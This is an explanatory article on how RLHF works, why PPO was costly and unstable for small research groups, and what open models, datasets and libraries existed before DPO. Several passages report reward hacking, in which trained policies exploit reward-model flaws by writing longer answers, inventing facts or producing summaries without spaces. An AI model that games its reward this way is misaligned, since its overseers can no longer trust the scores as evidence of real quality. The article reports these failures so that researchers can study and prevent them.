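# Open preference-tuning tools and the academic invention of direct preference methods

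## How language models are trained from human preferences

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's choices between alternative answers. It grew mostly out of research at OpenAI between 2017 and 2022, and the public came to know it through the company's chatbot, ChatGPT. At the start of 2023, few groups had the computing power, data and working code to run it. That May, researchers at Stanford published Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains on the same kind of choices without reinforcement learning, and a family of related methods followed. The timing does not prove that limited access to RLHF shaped the mathematics of these methods.

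### From continuing text to answering questions

Large language models begin with pretraining. The model takes in a stretch of text and predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the training procedure adjusts its parameters to make the actual next token more probable. Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, call this self-supervised learning because the correcting signal comes from the text itself, not from human annotators. Since no one has to label the text, pretraining can use a very large amount of it. Lambert (2026), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, gives a range of 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more.

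The result is a base model, which continues text and answers a question only when an answer is a likely continuation. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compares a base model with a tuned one using the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B completes the sentence with George W. Bush, then goes on to mention the governor of Florida, a law on internet gambling, John McCain and the fact that 2009 began on a Thursday. Tülu 3 405B, which has gone through RLHF and related training, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

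The simplest step from the first behaviour towards the second is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). People write example answers to a set of prompts, and the model learns to imitate them through the same next-token objective as before, which raises the probability of each token in an example given the prompt and the preceding part of the answer. SFT is good at getting a model to answer at all, and in the right format, but poor at teaching it that one answer is better than another. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, pointed out that the imitation objective does not distinguish an important error, such as an invented fact, from an unimportant one, such as a different synonym. The objective also pushes the model to give probability to every human example, including the bad ones. Example answers also don't show the model what to avoid.

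### Why researchers ask for comparisons

Another drawback of demonstrations is that somebody has to be able to produce them. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted a method for tasks in which a person can recognise good behaviour without being able to demonstrate it, such as a robot backflip. They worked on simulated robots and Atari games, with no language involved. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and took three to five seconds on average to pick the better one. About an hour of these comparisons was enough to teach the robot the backflip. The researchers also reported that in some domains people found it easier to compare clips than to give absolute scores.

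With text, too, deciding which of two summaries is better takes less skill and time than writing a good one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), who introduced DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization*, likewise observe that relative judgments are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. Numerical grades are a third option, but Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, found in early experiments that people struggled to give consistent fine-grained numbers. Their tests on synthetic tasks indicated that comparisons were almost as useful as numerical grades. The standard unit of data is therefore the preference pair, which consists of a prompt and two answers, one marked as preferred (chosen) and the other as rejected.

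Each preference takes only a few seconds to give, but people often disagree, so collecting a usable dataset also took a good deal of supervision. When Ziegler and colleagues chose the best of four texts, they agreed with one another about 60% of the time, against 25% for guessing. They agreed with their hired labelers only 38% of the time on sentiment and 46% on summaries. Stiennon and colleagues responded by giving their labelers detailed instructions, a shared chat room and regular individual feedback. Their labelers then agreed with the researchers on 77% of pairs, while the researchers agreed among themselves on 73%. Guessing gets 50% on a pair, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable.

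### From choices to scores

Reinforcement learning needs a number to maximise, and a pile of choices is not a number. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 for estimating scores from paired contests. It assumes that every answer y to a prompt x has a hidden score, its reward r(x, y), and that the chance of a person preferring answer 1 to answer 2 depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

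P(answer 1 preferred) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Christiano and colleagues compare the scheme to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings estimates the chance that one beats the other.

Suppose two answers have rewards of 2.0 and 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and σ(1.5) is about 0.82, so the model predicts that people will choose the first answer 82% of the time. Rewards of 12.0 and 10.5 give the same 82%. Equal rewards give 50%.

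In practice the rewards are unknown, so researchers train a network, the reward model, to estimate them. It is usually a copy of the language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. Training minimises −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over the collected pairs. In the example, if the person chose the first answer, the loss is 0.20 and the parameters change little. If the person chose the second, the loss is 1.70, and the update pushes the first reward down and the second up. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the loss, so researchers set the zero point by convention. Stiennon and colleagues set it so that the human-written summaries score zero on average.

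The Bradley-Terry model implies that raters almost never make mistakes when one option is much better than the other, but real raters make them at a fairly constant rate. Christiano and colleagues accounted for this by assuming a 10% chance that the person answers at random.

### The three stages

Ziegler and colleagues brought the method to language models in 2019, using a 774-million-parameter version of OpenAI's GPT-2. They sampled four answers per prompt from the pretrained model, had people pick the best, fitted a reward model to the picks and then trained the language model to score well on it. People wrote no demonstrations. The researchers used 5,000 comparisons to train models to continue a passage in a positive or vividly descriptive style, and people preferred the results to the original model's at least 86% of the time. Summarisation went less well. After 60,000 comparisons, the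 models were what the researchers call "smart copiers", lifting whole sentences from the source. Some labelers seem to have checked for copying as a quick test of accuracy, so training on their choices would have rewarded it.

Stiennon and colleagues added an initial SFT stage, in which they trained their models to imitate summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts. They then repeatedly collected comparisons, fitted the reward model and optimised against it, gathering 64,832 comparisons in total. People preferred the summaries of their 1.3-billion-parameter model to the human reference 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times that size trained with SFT alone. Part of the advantage of human feedback came from length, since the models trained with it wrote longer summaries. At 6.7 billion parameters, length explained about a third of the gap.

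InstructGPT, in 2022, extended the recipe from summaries to instructions of every kind. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, started from GPT-3 and hired about 40 contractors. Their procedure became the standard form of RLHF:

1. Supervised fine-tuning. Contractors write good answers to prompts, and the model trains to imitate them (about 13,000 training prompts).
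2. Reward modelling. Contractors rank between four and nine model answers to a prompt, and a reward model trains on every pair within the ranking (about 33,000 prompts). A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs.
3. Reinforcement learning. The model answers fresh prompts (about 31,000), the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm shifts the model towards answers that score well. No person labels anything at this stage.

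Labelers preferred the output of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to that of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3 had a few worked examples in its prompt, which is the fairer test. SFT alone did better than GPT-3 with a careful prompt but worse than the full three stages. The labelers came from the same vendors and followed OpenAI's instructions, but a separate group who had produced none of the training data ranked the models in much the same order.

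Ouyang and colleagues measure computation in petaflop/s-days, each the work of a machine that performs 10^15 operations a second for one day. Pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, SFT at the same size took 4.9, and reinforcement learning took 60. They conclude that the added computation is modest, and for OpenAI it was, since SFT and reinforcement learning together took under 2% as much as pretraining. But a group that downloads a pretrained model doesn't have to do the pretraining, so its relevant comparison is between SFT and reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning took about twelve times as much computation as SFT, not counting payments to labelers.

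### What the reinforcement learning maximises

Two networks matter in the third stage besides the reward model. The policy, π, is the language model in training. The reference model, π_ref, is a frozen copy of the model as it stood at the start of the stage, normally the SFT model. The aim is to find the policy that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x))

where the prompts x come from a dataset and the answers y come from the policy itself. The first term is the expected reward: on average, the policy should write answers that the reward model scores highly. The second is the KL penalty. KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the average, over answers the policy writes, of log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x). It is zero when the two models give the same probabilities and grows as they part.

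The coefficient β controls how strongly the policy is penalized for departing from the reference model. If the policy makes an answer ten times as likely as it was under the reference model, the penalty is β times the natural logarithm of 10, or about 2.3β. With β at 0.1, an answer with a reward of 2.0 loses 0.23 and nets 1.77. With β at 1, the penalty exceeds the reward and the answer nets −0.3.

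The penalty keeps the policy close to the starting model because the reward model has seen only roughly the kind of answers that model writes, and its scores mean little outside that range. Without the penalty, the policy will find text that scores well but reads badly. Ziegler and colleagues showed that the further they let the policy move, the higher the reward and the less natural the samples. Stiennon and colleagues add that the penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single type of answer. It does not prevent all damage, however. InstructGPT's scores fell on several public benchmarks, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. Ouyang and colleagues recovered most of the loss by mixing ordinary pretraining updates into the reinforcement learning, which worked better than raising the penalty's weight, β.

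The objective is an average over answers that the policy generates. Because those answers consist of discrete tokens, one cannot directly differentiate the reward with respect to the policy's parameters, as one can with the SFT loss. This is why the method uses reinforcement learning. OpenAI used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an algorithm that repeatedly samples answers, scores them and makes limited adjustments to the policy.

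### Who could do this in early 2023

OpenAI could train language models from human preferences. It had published the three papers that established the method, and InstructGPT had shown all three stages of training working on a very large model. OpenAI had released the human comparisons of summaries from 2020, but not the data behind InstructGPT.

The evidence is thinner for everyone else. Liesenfeld, Lopez and Dingemanse (2023), in *Opening up ChatGPT*, surveyed 15 open alternatives to ChatGPT as they stood in June 2023 and found that at best half shared the data from the reinforcement learning stage. They call the lack of such data a major performance bottleneck for smaller teams, because producing it takes labour-intensive annotation. But they treat all 15 projects as language models with RLHF, so their survey cannot show how many had actually used it. In *Lecture 6*, Lambert says that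 when the DPO paper came out, many groups were struggling to get open replications of RLHF going, and most models called "aligned" were "just SFT". He is speaking from memory, as someone who later built open models with DPO, and gives no count. Elsewhere, he gives Alpaca and Vicuna, two early open chat models, as examples of the 2023 style.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) was the obvious place to stop because it runs on an ordinary supervised training loop, with one model and no sampling. By 2023, a group did not need people to write the demonstrations either. Liesenfeld and colleagues describe the spread of synthetic instruction data, such as the Baize corpus, which its makers produced by having ChatGPT converse with itself. A small team could use thousands of fluent synthetic answers to train a model that answered questions, but it would still have no preference pairs, reward model or working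 reinforcement learning code.

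## Why PPO was costly and unstable for small groups

A team that had a fine-tuned model, some preference pairs and a reward model still had to complete the third stage of RLHF. In early 2023 the standard algorithm for that stage was PPO, a general reinforcement learning method that OpenAI researchers had published in 2017. Applying PPO to a language model means treating the writing of an answer as a series of decisions. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) describes each token as an action, the prompt plus the answer so far as the state, and a whole answer as an episode.

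### One PPO step

Each PPO step begins with the policy writing an answer to every prompt in a batch. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) trained models to summarise Reddit posts, using 512 prompts per batch and answers of at most 53 tokens.

The reward model then gives each finished answer a single score. The reference model processes the same text and computes the probability it assigns to each token, which the KL penalty requires. Implementations commonly apply the penalty to each token, so a token's reward is −β times the difference between its log-probability under the policy and under the reference model. The last token's reward also includes the reward model's score.

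That leaves a problem of credit. A summary may score well because of one good phrase, and the score comes only at the end. If the update simply made every token of a high-scoring answer more likely, it would be right on average but very noisy. PPO therefore trains a value network, V, which estimates from the text so far how much reward is still to come. Comparing its estimates before and after a token indicates whether that token improved the prospects:

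δₜ = rₜ + V(after token t) − V(before token t)

Aₜ = δₜ + λδₜ₊₁ + λ²δₜ₊₂ + …

Here rₜ is the token's reward, and Aₜ is its advantage, an estimate of how much better it was than the policy's average choice at that point. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023) describe the constant λ, which lies between 0 and 1, as a compromise. When λ is 0, the advantage depends mostly on the value network, including its errors. Setting it to 1 makes the advantage depend on the rewards that actually followed, which are unbiased but vary a lot from sample to sample. Huang and colleagues used 0.95.

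Suppose, ignoring the KL penalty, that a three-token answer has a final score of 2.0 and the value network's estimates before the three tokens are 1.0, 1.4 and 0.6. The δ values are then 0.4, −0.8 and 1.4, and with λ at 0.95 the advantages are 0.90, 0.53 and 1.40, so the update will make all three tokens more likely. With λ at 0, the second token would have an advantage of −0.8, because the estimate fell after it, and the update would make it less likely.

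The policy's update maximises the average, over all the tokens in the batch, of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)

where ρ is the token's new probability divided by its probability when the policy sampled it. The clip function holds ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, and Huang and colleagues set ε to 0.2. For the first token in the example, the objective rises until the token is 1.2 times as likely as before and then stays at 1.08, so there is nothing to gain from pushing further. Meanwhile a second loss trains the value network to shrink the squared gap between its estimates and the rewards that followed. Huang and colleagues went over each batch four times in this way, then discarded it and sampled another.

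The clip keeps the policy near the version that generated the current batch. That version changes at every step, so many small updates can still add up to a large change. The KL penalty discourages the policy from moving far from a reference model that stays frozen for the whole run.

### Four networks in memory

| Network | Job in the step | Updated during PPO? |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Writes the answers | Yes |
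| Reference model | Supplies the probabilities for the KL penalty | No |
| Reward model | Scores each finished answer | No |
| Value network | Estimates the reward still to come | Yes |

*RPEG* (2026), a paper on software for PPO training, divides each training step into six operations: the policy generates text, the other three networks each process it, and then the policy and the value network are each updated. The four networks are usually about the same size. At 2 bytes per parameter, a 7-billion-parameter model takes up 14 GB, so four take up 56 GB.

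Those 56 GB hold only the parameters. Training computes a gradient for every parameter of the policy and the value network, which adds 28 GB at the same precision. The optimiser, which turns gradients into updates, keeps running averages of past gradients for both networks. Training also stores activations, the intermediate results of each pass, to compute the gradients. According to *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026), these additions make the two trained networks use most of the memory, while the reference model never needs stored activations.

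In *Efficient RLHF*, Santacroce, Lu and colleagues (2023) estimated that PPO on Llama 7B would need 220 GB of memory with a batch of one answer, including about 112 GB for the models and 101 GB for activations. The graphics processor (GPU) they used, Nvidia's A100, holds 80 GB. They estimated that PPO needed more than three times the memory of SFT and called it infeasible for most practitioners. The 220 GB is a scaled-up estimate because the team, who worked at Microsoft, never ran the full version "due to its extreme cost".

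Running PPO with LoRA, which freezes a network's parameters and trains a small set of added weights, brought the total down to 68 GB. The models took up 53 GB of that, close to the 56 GB for four plain copies, so PPO still needed memory for four networks even with few weights to train.

Groups that trained all the parameters needed more hardware. Zheng and colleagues, working with 7-billion-parameter models, used machines that each had eight 80 GB A100s and a terabyte of main memory. Huang and colleagues used machines with eight of Nvidia's newer H100s, and at 6.9 billion parameters they still had to move the reference and reward models off the GPUs into main memory. Groups can reduce the hardware they need by choosing a smaller reward model or merging networks. *Crystal* (2023) describes a system that uses one network as policy, value network and reward model, and so keeps two models instead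 of four. DPO also keeps two, the policy and the reference model, without merging networks.

### Why sampling is slow

In SFT the example answer already exists, so the model can process all its tokens in one parallel pass. In PPO the policy must generate each new answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. A 53-token summary therefore takes 53 sequential passes, and each pass leaves much of the GPU idle.

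In Santacroce and colleagues' LoRA version of PPO, the passes that involved no learning took 17.23 seconds per answer, about 92% of the total, and the parameter updates took 1.52 seconds. They had room in memory for only one answer at a time. When they rebuilt the system around a single shared base model, four answers fit at once, and the passes without learning fell to 4.88 seconds per answer. A group with little memory therefore also trained more slowly, because it had to sample in small batches.

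PPO also requires a group to keep sampling new answers during training, because the clipped objective is only a good guide close to the policy that wrote the batch, and the policy changes too much after a few updates. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) calls PPO "inherently sample-inefficient" for this reason. Huang and colleagues' SFT run made one pass through 116,722 existing human-written summaries, while in their PPO runs the policy wrote a million summaries in nearly 2,000 batches.

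PPO also needs more passes and updates per batch than SFT. *Crystal* counts them for an earlier system, Rainier, which was trained with PPO using four separate models. Each iteration took 5 + 2s forward passes, 2s backward passes and 2s optimiser updates, where s is the number of learning steps per batch. With s at 4, as in Huang and colleagues' runs, that is 13 forward passes, 8 backward passes and 8 updates, compared with one of each per batch for SFT.

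### How a run goes wrong

A group with enough GPUs could still finish with a worse model than it started with. One cause is that reward scores have no fixed zero point. Adding 10 to all of one prompt's scores changes neither the reward model's predictions, which depend only on differences between scores, nor the best possible policy, but it does change the noise in training. Suppose the policy samples two answers that score 12.0 and 10.5, and the update weights each answer by its raw score. Both answers become more likely, with only a seventh more weight on the better one, and the result depends heavily on which answers the policy happened to sample. Subtracting the average score, 11.25, gives weights of +0.75 and −0.75, which make the better answer more likely and the worse one less likely.

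Rafailov and colleagues derived the term that should be subtracted from the reward in RLHF. For each prompt it is β log Σ π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β), which cannot be computed exactly because the sum runs over every possible answer. They argue that without this term the gradient can have high variance. A learned value network can stand in for it but is itself hard to train. Stiennon and colleagues set the reward's zero point using human-written summaries, which amounts to estimating the sum from one sample.

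Their analysis favours DPO, which needs no such term, but there is independent evidence that the scale of rewards varies between training runs. Huang and colleagues trained each of their reward models with four random seeds, and at 2.8 billion parameters the mean score on the validation data was 0.9, with a standard deviation of 2.4 between seeds. However, *Unpacking DPO and PPO* reports that PPO was "quite robust" to reward models with very different output ranges, so a good implementation can handle much of this variation.

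The value network adds its own errors. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes predicting the eventual reward of a partial answer as extremely hard, and a wrong prediction can reverse an update. If the network in the three-token example had estimated 2.5 instead of 1.4 before the second token, that token's advantage would have been −0.57. The update would then have made the token less likely, even though the answer scored well.

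These errors are worst at the start of training. Huang and colleagues, like OpenAI before them, initialized the value network as a copy of the reward model, whose output is meaningful only at the end of an answer. In one of their examples, the reward model gave −4.87 at the first token of a summary whose final score was 0.65. They still recommend the copy, citing evidence that it improves the early updates. Zheng and colleagues call it "a less-than-perfect choice" and advise training the value network by itself for a while before updating the policy. In their tests, the different starting points converged to similar results.

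Reward hacking is harder to notice. Every reward model overrates some outputs, and the policy learns to produce them. Zheng and colleagues looked at the test cases where their reward model disagreed most with people. In one, a user asks for a recipe for kleicha, an Iraqi speciality. People preferred an answer that asks for more details, but the reward model scored another answer higher, even though it wrongly describes kleicha as a kind of porridge. On their Chinese data, the reward model gave higher scores to longer answers that contained invented facts.

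When Zheng and colleagues ran PPO without special precautions, the reward rose and the losses converged smoothly, but people and GPT-4 did not find the answers better. A small group watching only those curves would have thought the run was going well. Meanwhile, the answers grew longer and more predictable to the model, and the KL divergence from the reference model shifted sharply. Zheng and colleagues advise monitoring these quantities instead of the reward.

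Huang and colleagues saw the same failure in two of their 1-billion-parameter runs, where the KL divergence reached about 50 and 85. With β at 0.05, the penalty for a divergence of 85 is 4.25 points. The reward model's inflated scores more than offset it, so these two runs did better than the others on PPO's objective. The policy had learned to write summaries with no spaces between words, and GPT-3.5, acting as judge, preferred them to human summaries less than 20% of the time. The reward model may have been as much at fault as PPO, since reward models of that size agreed with GPT-3.5 on only about 40% of pairs, worse than guessing.

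Santacroce and colleagues had trouble with answers from StackExchange, a family of question-and-answer sites. Their models often learned to repeat themselves, and several attempts failed to fix this in the LoRA version. In comparisons judged by GPT-4, that version scored slightly below the SFT model it had started from, 49.4% to 51.7%. Users of those sites tend to prefer longer answers, so a reward model can easily learn to favour length itself.

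Small choices in the code also matter, including many that seem unrelated to reinforcement learning, such as dropout. This common training technique switches off random parts of a network on each pass, so the same token gets a slightly different probability each time. In PPO, the ratio ρ should be exactly 1 before the first update on a batch, but with dropout on, it isn't. The same variation makes the KL penalty unreliable, so Huang and colleagues turn dropout off.

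They also warn against padding short answers with the token that marks the end of an answer, as programmers often do to give answers a common length. The training code then ignores the real end token along with the padding, so the model never learns to stop and its summaries run on. This is a nuisance in SFT, but in PPO it also breaks the reward, because the reward model's score is meaningful only at the end token. Huang and colleagues give any summary without an end token a fixed reward of −1.

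Published advice on the settings conflicted. Anthropic had used a KL penalty weight of 0.001 and found that the penalty made little difference. Zheng and colleagues used 0.05 and found the penalty critical to stability. Earlier studies had also disagreed about the entropy bonus, a reward for keeping the policy's choices varied. Zheng and colleagues found that its effect depended so much on the exact setting and code that they recommended leaving it out.

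### Two published recipes

Zheng and colleagues, a group at Fudan University in Shanghai working with ByteDance, published their account in July 2023, two months after DPO. They wrote that the lack of open implementations had held back research, and that RLHF often ended in "repeated failure". Their remedy, PPO-max, combines the precautions that worked in their tests. It normalises and clips the rewards, applies the KL penalty, trains the value network in advance, keeps only a small store of old samples and mixes in some ordinary pretraining text. It ran stably for 10,000 steps.

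*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models* trained its English reward model on 160,000 pairs released by Anthropic and hired annotators to label 39,000 pairs in Chinese. People then compared the PPO-max models with the SFT models they started from. On English prompts meant to test harmlessness, they preferred the PPO-max answer 62% of the time and the SFT answer 5%. On helpfulness, the split was 44% to 30%. In harmlessness comparisons with ChatGPT, judged by GPT-4, the English model lost 24% of the time, down from 45% before PPO. The paper acknowledges that it aimed for stability rather than the best final model, and that it did not study other model sizes in depth.

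Huang and colleagues set out to reproduce OpenAI's 2020 summarisation work in the open, including its finding that larger models gain more, and they say they were the first to do so. Their paper came out in March 2024, more than three years after the original. They chose summaries because these are short, quick to train on and easier to judge than general instructions, so success here is weaker evidence about chat models. They used EleutherAI's open Pythia models with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, and ran every stage with four random seeds. They kept a single learning rate throughout, whereas OpenAI had searched for a good rate at each stage. The paper lists 25 implementation details, ranging from where to put a space to how to compute PPO's probability ratio.

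With those details in place, PPO worked. GPT-3.5 preferred the summaries of the best 6.9-billion-parameter model to human ones nearly 80% of the time, and both larger sizes beat the 1.3-billion-parameter model that OpenAI had released. The PPO models wrote longer summaries than the SFT models, which accounts for part of the gain, but they still won at similar lengths. Rescaling the rewards in each batch, a detail from the older code, made the summaries shorter and lowered their win rate, but at equal length it made no difference to the win rate.

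The team came mostly from Hugging Face, which hosts open models and maintains a popular training library, and all the computation ran on the company's H100 cluster. A university group could copy the recipe afterwards, but it could hardly have afforded the million-sample runs, across several model sizes and seeds, needed to develop it.

### A public model that lost to its base

The Stanford researchers who developed DPO had neither recipe in May 2023. They used trlX, an open library from a group called CarperAI, and ran into its limits. For an experiment on the sentiment of film reviews, they ran the library's unmodified PPO and also a version that they had changed to normalise the rewards and tuned further. They kept these changes in their other PPO runs.

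For dialogue, Rafailov and colleagues tried a public checkpoint, linked to trlX's example code, that someone else had trained with PPO on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. They tested various prompts and sampling temperatures, which control how random the answers are, but found no combination at which it did better than the base model Pythia-2.8B. The checkpoint's name indicates that it had 6 billion parameters, over twice as many as Pythia-2.8B. They dropped it as a baseline and instead approximated PPO by sampling 128 answers from a fine-tuned model and keeping the one that a reward model scored highest.

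This result comes from one checkpoint, judged by GPT-4, and it isn't clear whether the reward model, the PPO code or the settings caused the failure. Rafailov and colleagues were also proposing a rival method. Still, this was the PPO model they could get for this dataset, from what they call a well-known source, and another small group would probably have started from that source's example code.

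In *RLHF roundup*, a 2024 post on his newsletter Interconnects, Lambert wrote that some prominent friends in the field thought the open-source tools for large-scale RLHF were "largely broken". He called the software that open groups relied on extremely fickle and out of touch with what industry used. These are second-hand opinions, though Lambert had worked on one of the most popular tools himself. Large companies had been wary of reinforcement learning too. On the Latent Space podcast episode *The Origin and Future of RLHF*, he quoted the paper on Meta's Llama 2, which describes reinforcement learning as "known for its instability" but then reports that it proved highly effective. He added that open and research groups had done little RLHF work at that scale. The reply to the sceptics is that PPO works when people implement it well, and Lambert reports in the 2024 post that his own group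 had a working version after "a few short grad student weeks".

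## What open models, datasets and libraries supplied by mid-2023

A group that wanted to try RLHF needed a pretrained model, example answers to imitate, preference pairs and training code. By May 2023 it could download all four, but they came from different makers and were not always compatible.

### Base models

Ben Wang and Aran Komatsuzaki released GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, in May 2021. In 2023 EleutherAI, an open research group, published Pythia, a suite of models with up to 12 billion parameters for studying how language models change with size and during training. Meta released LLaMA in February 2023, in sizes from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters.

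Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues (2023), in *OpenAssistant Conversations*, fine-tuned models from both Pythia and LLaMA, and they describe Pythia's licence as permissive and LLaMA's as bespoke and non-commercial. A university could therefore experiment on LLaMA, but a company could not build a product on it. The largest LLaMA model, with 65 billion parameters, averaged 67.2 on seven standard language-understanding tests, and the largest Pythia model, with 12 billion, averaged 60.3. The difference in size accounts for some of that gap.

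### Instruction data

In March 2023 a Stanford group showed how cheaply a base model could be trained to follow instructions. In *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on 52,000 instructions with answers. To generate them, the group gave text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model available through a paid interface, 175 human-written examples from an earlier project called self-instruct and had it write more like them. Stanford CRFM (2023), the university's centre for research on foundation models, put the cost of generating the data at under $500, or less than a cent per example. The whole model cost under $600 to reproduce.

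According to *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023), text-davinci-003 was the only model in OpenAI's instruct series trained with PPO. Alpaca learned to imitate that model, so it indirectly gained some of the benefit of a reinforcement learning stage whose code and data OpenAI had kept private. But Alpaca's dataset had only one answer per instruction, so later researchers had no comparisons with which to run that stage themselves.

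OpenAssistant, which published its data in April 2023, had people write all of its conversations. More than 13,500 volunteers contributed through a website. One person wrote an opening prompt, others wrote competing replies in the role of the assistant, and further volunteers ranked those replies from best to worst. Each conversation could branch from any reply, forming a tree. To combine conflicting rankings of the same replies, the project used a variant of Tideman's method, a procedure for counting ranked votes.

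The OpenAssistant Conversations dataset contained 161,443 messages in 35 languages, with 461,292 quality ratings. Many of the messages were prompts that nobody had yet answered, which made up 52,159 of the 66,497 conversation trees. Another 10,968 trees were complete and held 92,365 messages. Most messages were in English or Spanish, and the Spanish share was high because well-known figures in the Spanish machine learning community had publicised the project.

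The volunteers earned points and places on leaderboards instead of pay, and moderators watched a separate "Trollboard" of users whose contributions drew the most complaints. Companies donated the computing power. However, the project could not choose its contributors, and a small number of heavy users wrote a large share of the data. In a survey that drew 270 responses from the project's chat server, 89% identified as male and the median age was 26.

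Unlike Alpaca, OpenAssistant contained preferences, which Kilcher and colleagues used to train reward models and then run RLHF. The RLHF version of a 30-billion-parameter LLaMA had a higher chat rating than the SFT version (1068 against 979, on an Elo scale where ChatGPT scored 1110), but it solved fewer of the programming problems in HumanEval (15% against 20%). Kilcher and colleagues suggested, but did not test, that the difference lay in who wrote the ranked answers. OpenAI's labelers had ranked answers written by the SFT model, whereas OpenAssistant's volunteers ranked answers written by other volunteers, so the reward model would be less reliable when scoring a model's answers during reinforcement learning.

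They also report that models trained on the data consistently outperformed their base models, but in their own results Pythia 12B's average on the seven tests fell from 60.33 to 60.28 after training.

### Preference data from two companies

The other large collections of human preferences came from OpenAI and Anthropic. Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI had gathered 64,832 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless set, from 2022, is broader and larger, with 170,000 dialogues between a person and an automated assistant. Each dialogue ends with two alternative replies and a label for the one the person preferred.

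Neither source reports a cost, but the labels alone would have been expensive for a university. Dubois and colleagues paid crowdworkers about 30 cents per comparison in 2023. At that price, OpenAI's comparisons would cost about $19,500 and Anthropic's about $51,000. The real figures were probably higher, because OpenAI trained and supervised its labelers closely, and Anthropic's data also required people to hold the conversations.

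Anthropic released its data without an SFT checkpoint, and Rafailov and colleagues describe the replies as coming from a large but unknown language model. RLHF assumes that the answers people compared came from the model about to be trained, but a group using the Anthropic data had to train some other model, which would not necessarily have written those answers. The problem was milder with OpenAI's data because CarperAI had published a GPT-J model fine-tuned on the same kind of Reddit summaries, which could stand in for the original model.

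### Libraries

Leandro von Werra began TRL, a library for training language models with PPO, in 2020. CarperAI built trlX for the same purpose, and the citation for its version 0.6.0, released in March 2023, lists von Werra first among more than twenty contributors. That version added support for LLaMA and extended ILQL, a method that does reinforcement learning on a fixed set of answers without sampling new ones, to another family of models. Rajkumar Ramamurthy and colleagues released RL4LMs in October 2022. It bundled benchmark tasks, baselines and components for reinforcement learning on text, and was aimed more at standard text-generation tasks than at chat assistants.

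All three gave a group PPO code that ran, but it did not always train good models, as the public checkpoint that lost to its base model had shown. Dubois and colleagues noted that off-the-shelf implementations tended to rescale the advantages separately within each minibatch, and found that this made training unstable when the minibatches were small. They rescaled across the whole batch instead.

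Dubois and colleagues started from OpenAI's 2019 code for learning from preferences, which predates InstructGPT. They note that OpenAI did not release the InstructGPT code, so they worked out from the published description that the value network should start as a copy of the reward model. They found that this raised the reward much more than starting from the SFT model.

### AlpacaFarm's simulated annotators

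*AlpacaFarm* came out in May 2023, the same month as DPO, and all eight members of the Alpaca team were among its authors. Dubois and colleagues tried to remove what they saw as three obstacles to research on human feedback: the cost of labels, the lack of a trustworthy way to evaluate models, and the absence of working reference code.

AlpacaFarm replaced paid annotators with OpenAI models prompted to choose between two answers. A single GPT-4 prompt agreed with the majority vote of three people about 65% of the time, about as often as a fourth person did (66%). AlpacaFarm rejected this prompt as a simulator because its choices were too consistent. People disagree with one another and with themselves, and this noise affects reward models trained on their choices. AlpacaFarm therefore used a pool of 13 simulated annotators with different prompts and examples, five running on GPT-4, four on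 ChatGPT and four on text-davinci-003. Two had instructions to prefer long or short answers. For training data, it also flipped 25% of the labels at random.

When PPO or a rival method kept pushing the reward higher, models trained on human labels improved up to a point and then got worse, because they had begun to exploit the reward model's mistakes. The noisy simulator reproduced this rise and fall. With the single GPT-4 prompt, the models kept improving, so a researcher relying on it would have concluded that one could optimise for much longer than is safe. When the team separated the two sources of variation, the random flips accounted for most of the effect.

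Human comparisons cost $300 per thousand. The 13 simulated annotators cost $12 per thousand, and the noisy version used for training cost $6. The noisy version cost half as much because flipping a quarter of the labels is equivalent to replacing half of them with coin tosses, which need no paid queries. The paper summarizes simulated feedback as 45 times cheaper than human feedback.

To check the simulator, the team collected 10,000 human comparisons for $3,000. They gave 34 candidates on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, a 25-question test and hired the 16 who agreed with the researchers most often. Every method started from the same LLaMA 7B model, fine-tuned on 10,000 Alpaca examples. The team trained each method on simulated preferences and evaluated it with simulated judges, then repeated both steps with human preferences and human judges for the more promising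 methods. The figures below show the percentage of comparisons in which judges preferred a model's answer to text-davinci-003's.

| Method | How it uses the preferences | Simulated | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Reinforcement learning against a reward model | 46.8 | 55.1 |
| Best-of-n | Samples several answers and returns the one with the highest reward | 45.0 | 50.7 |
| Expert iteration | Fine-tunes on the winners of best-of-n | 41.9 | 45.7 |
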